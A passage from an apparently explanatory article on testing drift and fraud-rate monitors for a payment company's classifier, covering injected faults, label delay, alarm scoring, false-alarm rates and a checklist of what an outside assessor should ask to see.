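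| Classifier passes all petrol-station fraud | 20 frauds a day | The segment's alarm goes off, and the overall alarm takes days longer |
| Low-scored frauds that nobody reports | 50 a day | No alarm from reported labels. An even 1% audit needs about 18 days |
| None | – | No alarm |

If the monitor detects a fault that it shouldn't be able to detect, the test probably has an error, such as a leaked label.

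The tester should also give each injected miss a reporting date drawn from real misses. Suppose the tester lowers recall to 60% by turning 200 caught frauds into passed ones. Those frauds had labels on the first day because investigators reviewed the alerts. If the tester keeps these dates, one-day recall drops to 69.8%. In live use, the company would have to wait for cardholders to report the missed frauds, and one-day recall would be 83.3%.

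### Scoring the alarms

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) proposes rules for counting alarms. Each injected fault opens a detection window of fixed length. The first alarm in the window counts as a detection, any others are repeats, and an alarm outside every window is false. The window has to allow for label delay. If an alarm uses only 120-day-old cohorts, every correct alarm would fall outside a 30-day window and be counted as false.

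Detection times can mislead on their own because they leave out missed changes, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes about its own measure of delay. Suppose one monitor detects two of ten faults, after an average of one day, and another detects nine, after an average of six days. The first looks faster, even though it misses eight faults. If each miss counts as a full 30-day window, the average is 24.2 days for the first monitor and 8.4 days for the second.

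A low false alarm rate can be just as misleading. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran input monitors for 30 days on data that did not shift and counted the days with alarms, then repeated the test with shifts of different sizes. A monitor based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions, had very few false alarms at its default settings but detected almost none of the shifts. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also had few false alarms, but it raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with a shift.

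To compare monitors fairly, the company should first adjust them to the same false alarm rate, as Oda did, and then score them on data not used for the adjustment. It also needs many runs, because a monitor with no false alarms in ten runs could still have a rate of up to 26% per run (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 runs without a false alarm.

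### What an assessor should ask to see

An outside reviewer of a dashboard should first check that every chart shows the age of the cases and the share that have labels, with separate shares for alerts and passed payments. One day after the payments, the payment company has labels for 1,850 of 100,000 cases, or 1.9%. This combined share doesn't show that the company has labels for all 1,790 alerts but only 60 of the 98,210 passed payments, and all 60 are frauds.

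| Ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The four counts behind every rate, with label coverage and age | Recall for recent days with no note that labels are missing |
| The rule for cases without labels, and the cut-off date | The software counts unreported cases as correct, and nobody audits them |
| The reporting curve and the date of its last check | The curve comes from records that end at the cut-off |
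| The audit plan, with each case's chance of selection and the number of unanswered calls | Staff chose the cases by judgement or replaced difficult ones |
| The baseline and the expected number of false alarms a year, across all charts | The baseline restarts with every new model, with no fixed one beside it |
| Tables for important segments, with the number of positives in each | Only overall rates, or segments with a handful of cases |
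| Replay results with the original label dates | A test in which all labels arrive at once |
| Results for each injected fault and size, including misses | An average detection time and nothing else |
| A list of failures that the monitor can't detect | Nobody has written one |
| A record of real alarms and of failures that people found in other ways | Customers found the last few failures first |
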